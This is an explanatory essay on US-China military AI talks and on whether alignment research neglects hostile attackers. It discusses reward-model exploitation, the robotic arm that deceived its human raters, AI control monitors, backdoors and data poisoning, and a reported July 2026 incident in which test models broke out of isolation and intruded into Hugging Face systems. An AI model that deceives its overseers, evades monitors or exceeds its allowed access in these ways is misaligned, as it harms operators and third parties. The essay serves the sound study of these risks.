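In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. This rules out a fully automatic launch, in which someone like Petrov would have no chance to intervene. The agreement does not cover Russia. According to most accounts, Russia's Soviet-era Perimeter system could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

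Outsiders can hardly check whether a country keeps such a promise, because they cannot see how much its software does by itself. A country could invite observers to an exercise in which officers approved each simulated launch, then use different software the next day. Even perfect compliance would not protect a president from false information, because a human who orders a launch due to a corrupted warning system still controls the weapons in the sense of the 2024 agreement.

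Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thinks that agreement, which used notifications and shared information, mildly reduced the risk that naval encounters would escalate. A similar agreement for AI might help Blue persuade Red that the sinking of the patrol boat was an accident. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and warns that sharing information could reveal a country's capabilities or help a rival improve its AI.

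Red may not believe Blue if Blue only says the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. Blue would be more convincing if it grounded its other drones and let Red see the relevant logs. But grounding them would reveal to Red that Blue's patrols had stopped, so Blue might prefer to say nothing.

### The 2026 talks

According to Fudan University, the United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after their presidents agreed to the idea at a San Francisco summit the previous November. The meeting focused on military uses of AI, but according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

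The two governments returned to the subject in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, hold another round of talks in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The military memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, because a government whose radar has just failed needs to reach the people in charge of the other side's forces.

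US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they had to report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

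As Bessent describes it, each government would use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own models. That suits cases where an AI agent escapes its developers' control, but it is less suited to sabotage, because a victim that suspected the other government would have to tell that government the attack had worked. The channel is easier to check than a promise of restraint, because each side can place test calls and compare the reports it receives with incidents it learns about in other ways.

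President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which could exclude many smaller strikes. His account comes from only one side, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who approved a list of targets from a poisoned system would satisfy either wording.

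Progress may depend on officials below Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

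Some of the most useful precautions don't require an agreement between adversaries. Hoffman and Kim advise armed forces to use AI for narrow questions and leave the interpretation of an adversary's intentions to people. They also want senior leaders to help test the systems they will rely on, so that those leaders can recognise a failure. A Blue president who had practised for the loss of the launcher software, and knew which forces could operate without it, would have less reason to strike first after finding a backdoor, regardless of what Red had promised.

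## Does alignment research underrate deliberate attack?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives their developers and operators intend. One objection is that it assumes a benign environment and so underrates the danger from hostile states. This objection combines three claims: that alignment methods work only if nobody attacks them, that research priorities neglect attackers, and that this neglect makes estimates of loss-of-control risk too low. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, researchers might study attacks intensively and still have no method that withstands them.

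### Can alignment methods withstand an attack?

The non-profit FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that many alignment methods would fail if their components could be exploited. Most proposals for aligning a powerful system use other models, which FAR.AI calls helpers, to train the system or check its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and a helper called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has a weakness, the main model can learn to exploit it and earn high scores for bad answers.

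FAR.AI expected helpers to have such weaknesses because its researchers knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They rated each method by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

| Method | How it works | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A helper predicts human judgements and scores the main system | Medium | High | High |
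| Scalable oversight | AI helps people judge work that they could not check alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The system learns to copy human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A trusted model consults copies of itself, and a new model learns from the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Other software tests or inspects the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

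The ratings are subjective, and they depend on how developers use each method. Auditing is fairly safe as a single check at the end of training, but a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model for failing one check. If its engineers keep adjusting and retesting the model until it passes, the model may have learned to fool the test.

FAR.AI worried mainly about the system in training, and much less about foreign states. It judged protecting an AI system from outsiders during development to be "challenging but solvable", for example by training it on a network with no outside connection. An isolated network would not protect the helpers from the main system, because they have to interact with it to do their job.

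But an outsider could exploit the same weakness, for instance by poisoning the examples from which a reward model learns. FAR.AI also considered what would happen if nobody ever learned to make AI systems robust, meaning that attackers could always find a practical way to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could then trick even a well-intentioned system into harming its owners' interests, and states would have good reason to try. FAR.AI put the probability that robustness is never solved at 35%. It gave 45% to a solution that arrives only after AI has transformed society, and 20% to one that arrives before.

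Attacks have become harder since 2023. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt injections succeeded less often as the year went on, although sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with contributions from more than 100 people in 13 countries, similarly concludes that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs, but that skilled people and automated attacks still get through consistently.

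The leading companies increasingly use AI helpers to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and the Singapore Consensus warns that nobody has verified the overseers' alignment. FAR.AI's argument therefore still applies, even though helpers may be harder to exploit than they were in 2023.

A method that fails under attack can still be useful. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that training on human feedback reduces accidental harm even though attackers can bypass it. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without an attacker, so that failure in one test does not hide success in the other.

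### The adversary inside training

Alignment researchers can reply that they already work against an adversary, because training itself searches for weaknesses. CNAS describes a robotic arm that developers trained to grasp objects, using feedback from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Nobody planned this deception, which arose because training reinforced whatever won the viewers' approval.

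Even a crude search can succeed. In FAR.AI's experiments with the Go program KataGo, an attacking program that started with random moves won decisively after as little as 0.3% of the amount of training KataGo had received. A capable model might also search deliberately if it had an objective that it expected its developers to remove and could detect when they were testing it.

These internal adversaries differ from a foreign state in their aims, access and knowledge.

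| | Training process | Misaligned model | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aims** | None of its own; it reinforces whatever scores well | Whatever objective the model has learned | An advantage over the system's owners |
| **Access** | A vast number of attempts against the helper | The tools and data its operators provide, with only indirect influence over its own weights | Public data, sensors, suppliers, insiders, cables and power supplies, but often few attempts |
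| **Knowledge** | Only the scores | Possibly how developers test models, and whether a test is under way | Intelligence about the operators and their plans, but perhaps little about the model |

Training is better than a state at finding weaknesses in a reward model because it involves so many attempts. But it does not save a weakness for the first night of a war, and it cannot jam a data link or put a false target in front of a second sensor. Work on reward models therefore gives researchers plenty of practice against repeated attempts to exploit weaknesses, but little against an opponent that chooses when to attack and targets several parts of a system at once.

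Research on AI control comes closest to covering both kinds of adversary, because it looks for ways to limit the damage if a model works against its operators for any reason. In one approach that the Singapore Consensus describes, people and a weaker, trusted model monitor a stronger, untrusted one. This could catch a saboteur's backdoor as well as accidental misalignment. But it depends on the weaker model being trustworthy, and a state that had poisoned a widely used web archive might have corrupted both models.

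CNAS recommends that national security agencies test their controls by giving a red team the powers of a misaligned model, such as the ability to send email or enter code repositories, and having it look for ways to do harm without being caught. To represent a hostile state as well, the team would need the ability to falsify logs, cut links and strike during a crisis. Few agencies would allow all of that on a live system, so most would probably have to build a realistic copy.

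### Do research priorities neglect attackers?

The clearest evidence of neglect is a call for research proposals from the US National Science Foundation that excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". In February 2023, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* invited proposals for a $20 million programme, run with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, to develop systems that would stay safe in unpredictable conditions. The failures it listed for prevention included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair description of misalignment.

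A researcher could therefore have won a grant to study an agent that runs past the coin by itself, but not an adversary who moves the coin. In October 2023, NSF announced awards worth $10.9 million. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call, so the exclusion is evidence of policy in that period, not of current policy.

It is also weak evidence about the whole field. Qi and colleagues note that DARPA was already funding defences against deception through its GARD programme. The US government was funding both kinds of research through different agencies, which is reasonable if the two groups learn from each other.

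Qi and colleagues worry that if academics call for rules on "AI safety" and assume that the term includes attacks, officials who use a narrower meaning may leave attacks out. Safety and security researchers have developed separate habits and vocabularies, as their counterparts did in the nuclear industry. The boundary between the two fields has never been fixed, though. A well-known 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues concentrated on accidents and treated security as a related field, while Hendrycks and colleagues placed many security problems within AI safety in 2021.

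Even FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that researchers had given adversarial inputs a great deal of attention, though with only modest progress. It found a lack of work on highly capable, general systems facing realistic attackers, since most experiments had tested small changes to an image's pixels. It also saw a gap in research on alignment methods that would keep working when some of their components were vulnerable.

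Attackers are much more prominent in the Singapore Consensus, which has no exclusion like NSF's. Its priorities for 2026 include training models to withstand adversarial inputs, defending agents against prompt injection, red-teaming, and building monitors that still work when someone tries to evade them. It also mentions insider threats. In one competition it cites, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

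But most of its attackers are users who want forbidden help, such as instructions for a crime, or fraudsters who hijack an agent. Red-teaming by developers has a similar emphasis. A user who bypasses safeguards still wants the model to work, whereas a hostile state may want it to fail its owner and may have corrupted it before any tester saw it. Some of the same tests will help against both, but a red team that types prompts into a finished model may never find a well-hidden backdoor.

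The charge of neglect is therefore more convincing for AI integrity, which means protecting a model from secret alteration. The Singapore Consensus recommends filtering abusive material and weapons knowledge out of training data, and tracing a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Its section on training data does not discuss examples an attacker has planted, although tracing could help find them. Banerjee and Aarne published a report on integrity in January 2026, and the ICML paper on secret loyalties urged researchers to prioritise that problem. Practice seems to have been behind too, since Forethought estimated that leading companies probably could not reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model.

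Researchers have started to fill this gap. Most of the experiments on poisoned pretraining data and secret loyalties date from 2025 and 2026, after FAR.AI's argument and NSF's call. Some of the work came from alignment research. *Sleeper Agents* planted backdoors to test whether safety training would remove hidden misbehaviour, and CNAS cites its results as evidence about misalignment. A defence ministry could use the same results to judge what a saboteur's backdoor might survive. Counting papers filed under "alignment" or "security" would miss this overlap and so be a poor measure of neglect.

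### Are estimates of loss-of-control risk too low?

Researchers have no agreed estimate of loss-of-control risk to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability for loss of control and says that expert opinion varies greatly, with some experts considering it implausible. The report does set out how to assess the risk. To cause loss of control, an AI system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

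The report covers attackers in one paragraph of its discussion of propensity. It says someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine control out of malice, because they think humans should have less control over AI, or because they have become emotionally attached to the system. The report then turns to misalignment, which it calls "a more common concern". Malice could include a hostile state's motives, but the paragraph does not mention a state corrupting another country's system.

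The report's treatment of opportunity has a similar gap. One factor in opportunity is access, which the report defines as the channels through which an AI system can affect the world. Access is a good guide to how much damage a system could do, but it doesn't measure how easily outsiders can affect the system through its training data, its sensors or the emails it reads. Two systems with identical permissions would look equally risky even if one read only its owner's files and the other read messages from a hostile government.

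The Singapore Consensus accepts that loss of control may range from "accidental to intentional", but the intentional cases in its section on the subject involve people who decide to release highly autonomous systems. The section does not describe an attacker who compromises someone else's system.

Assessments based on a model's behaviour may have more trouble with attackers. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) draws on the conditions that lead people to do harm and looks for corresponding behaviour in AI systems. A dormant backdoor would produce no such behaviour until its trigger appeared, so a corrupted model could look safe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only AI systems that seek power, not those that are merely unpredictable, which would include a system that a saboteur had made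 erratic.

Methods from safety engineering leave more room for considering deliberate attack. In their hazard analysis, Carlucci and colleagues ask what would happen if the people in charge acted on "corrupted, delayed, or incorrect feedback". An intruder or a broken cable could cause this, so an analyst can use the question to consider both attacks and accidents.

The effect of leaving attackers out depends on how likely a loss of control would be without them. If the two causes are independent, the total risk is:

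$$R = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - a)$$

- *R* is the chance of a loss of control from any cause.
- *s* is the chance of a spontaneous one.
- *a* is the chance that an attack causes one.

If *a* is 0.5% and *s* is 1%, the total is about 1.5%, and an analyst who ignored attackers would miss a third of the risk. If *s* is 10% instead, the total is about 10.4%, and the analyst would miss less than a twentieth. Attackers therefore add a larger share of the risk for people who think misalignment is unlikely to cause a loss of control. People who think it very likely can ignore attackers without changing their estimate of the total much, though they would still need different defences against attackers.

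The two causes are not really independent, since an attacker may trigger existing misalignment, so *a* should usually be higher for a badly aligned system. An expert who gives an overall probability of losing control may already have allowed for sabotage, in which case adding *a* would count it twice. The published assessments seem to leave out a real cause, but nobody knows how much it would add to the risk.

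### Misalignment without an attacker

CNAS argues in *Off Target* that compromise and misalignment share symptoms and tools but are separate problems, mainly because misalignment can occur without an attacker. A government cannot stop a model from learning the wrong objective in training by deterring a rival, catching a spy or negotiating a treaty.

CNAS uses the example of a targeting system to explain why greater capability may make misalignment worse. Better training should help a system that is bad at recognising tanks, but if the system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version may only find more of them. A misaligned system may also take a series of steps towards its objective and resist correction, whereas an unreliable system's mistakes are less likely to compound.

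This difference is less clear than it seems, because some backdoors also worked better in larger models, and several newer models have misbehaved less than their predecessors. CNAS makes a stronger case that recent training methods constantly push models towards misalignment. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and unless developers close every loophole, it also rewards cheating that goes unnoticed.

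A misaligned model could itself become the attacker, without any foreign agent. Developers now use models to write training code, generate data and help evaluate new models, which CNAS compares to giving a model an insider's access. A misaligned model with that access could plant a backdoor in its successor or overlook a fault in it.

An incident in July 2026 showed how far a spontaneous failure can go. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to reveal their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended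 by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes that first statement, in which Hugging Face said that an AI agent had carried out the attack but that it did not know which language model the agent used. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had also gone to the police before it learned of OpenAI's part in the incident. That was sensible, since the intrusion looked like a crime, but officials at a defence ministry attacked during a crisis might have suspected a foreign government.

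Booth reports that observers consider this the first real case of loss of control, and that the immediate consequences were limited. The incident falls well short of the international report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. But in February that report had found the relevant abilities only in rudimentary forms and mostly in laboratories. Within five months, models had used some of these abilities against a real company. The incident had nothing to do with hostile states, and it gave anyone relying on the February evidence a reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

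### Do security analysts underrate spontaneous failure?

The opposite charge is that specialists in adversaries pay too little attention to AI systems that fail without one. The best evidence for this is the Pentagon's January memorandum, which accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. The memorandum did not define the phrase, but CNAS found that the lexicon of the department's AI office defines alignment in terms of whether AI models represent human preferences or values in their behaviour and outputs. This makes it much more likely that the department meant AI alignment and knowingly accepted some risk of misalignment.

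Accepting a risk is different from underrating it, however. A commander may reasonably field an imperfect system if the alternative is losing a battle. The decision is harder to defend if nobody has measured how often the system misbehaves, and CNAS says there has been little research into whether military settings make misalignment more likely. It suggests they may, because the conditions of war are unfamiliar to models and because military work requires secrecy and deception, while developers have mostly trained models to be open and honest.

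Military history supports taking spontaneous failure seriously. Besides the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, CNAS cites a software timing error that stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Iraq fired the missile but did nothing to cause the software error.

Security methods can miss failures that no attacker caused, because they assume there is an attacker. An investigator may find no stolen passwords, altered files or poisoned dataset and conclude that the system is sound, even if the model learned the wrong objective from genuine data.

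There is little evidence that security analysts as a group make this mistake. Many studies of attacks leave out accidents to keep the work manageable, just as some studies of misalignment leave out attackers. Security engineers have also developed some of the best protections against both attacks and accidents, such as strict limits on what an agent may do. OpenAI's response to the July incident drew on both security and alignment. Its technical report has separate lessons for each field, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training alongside plans for better security and monitoring.

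An agency with a limited budget could begin with measures that work whatever the cause of a failure, such as restricting permissions, keeping independent logs and practising how to shut a system down. It would then have to choose between measures that each address only one cause. For example, signed model files make it harder for an insider to swap the weights, while better reward models may prevent misalignment.
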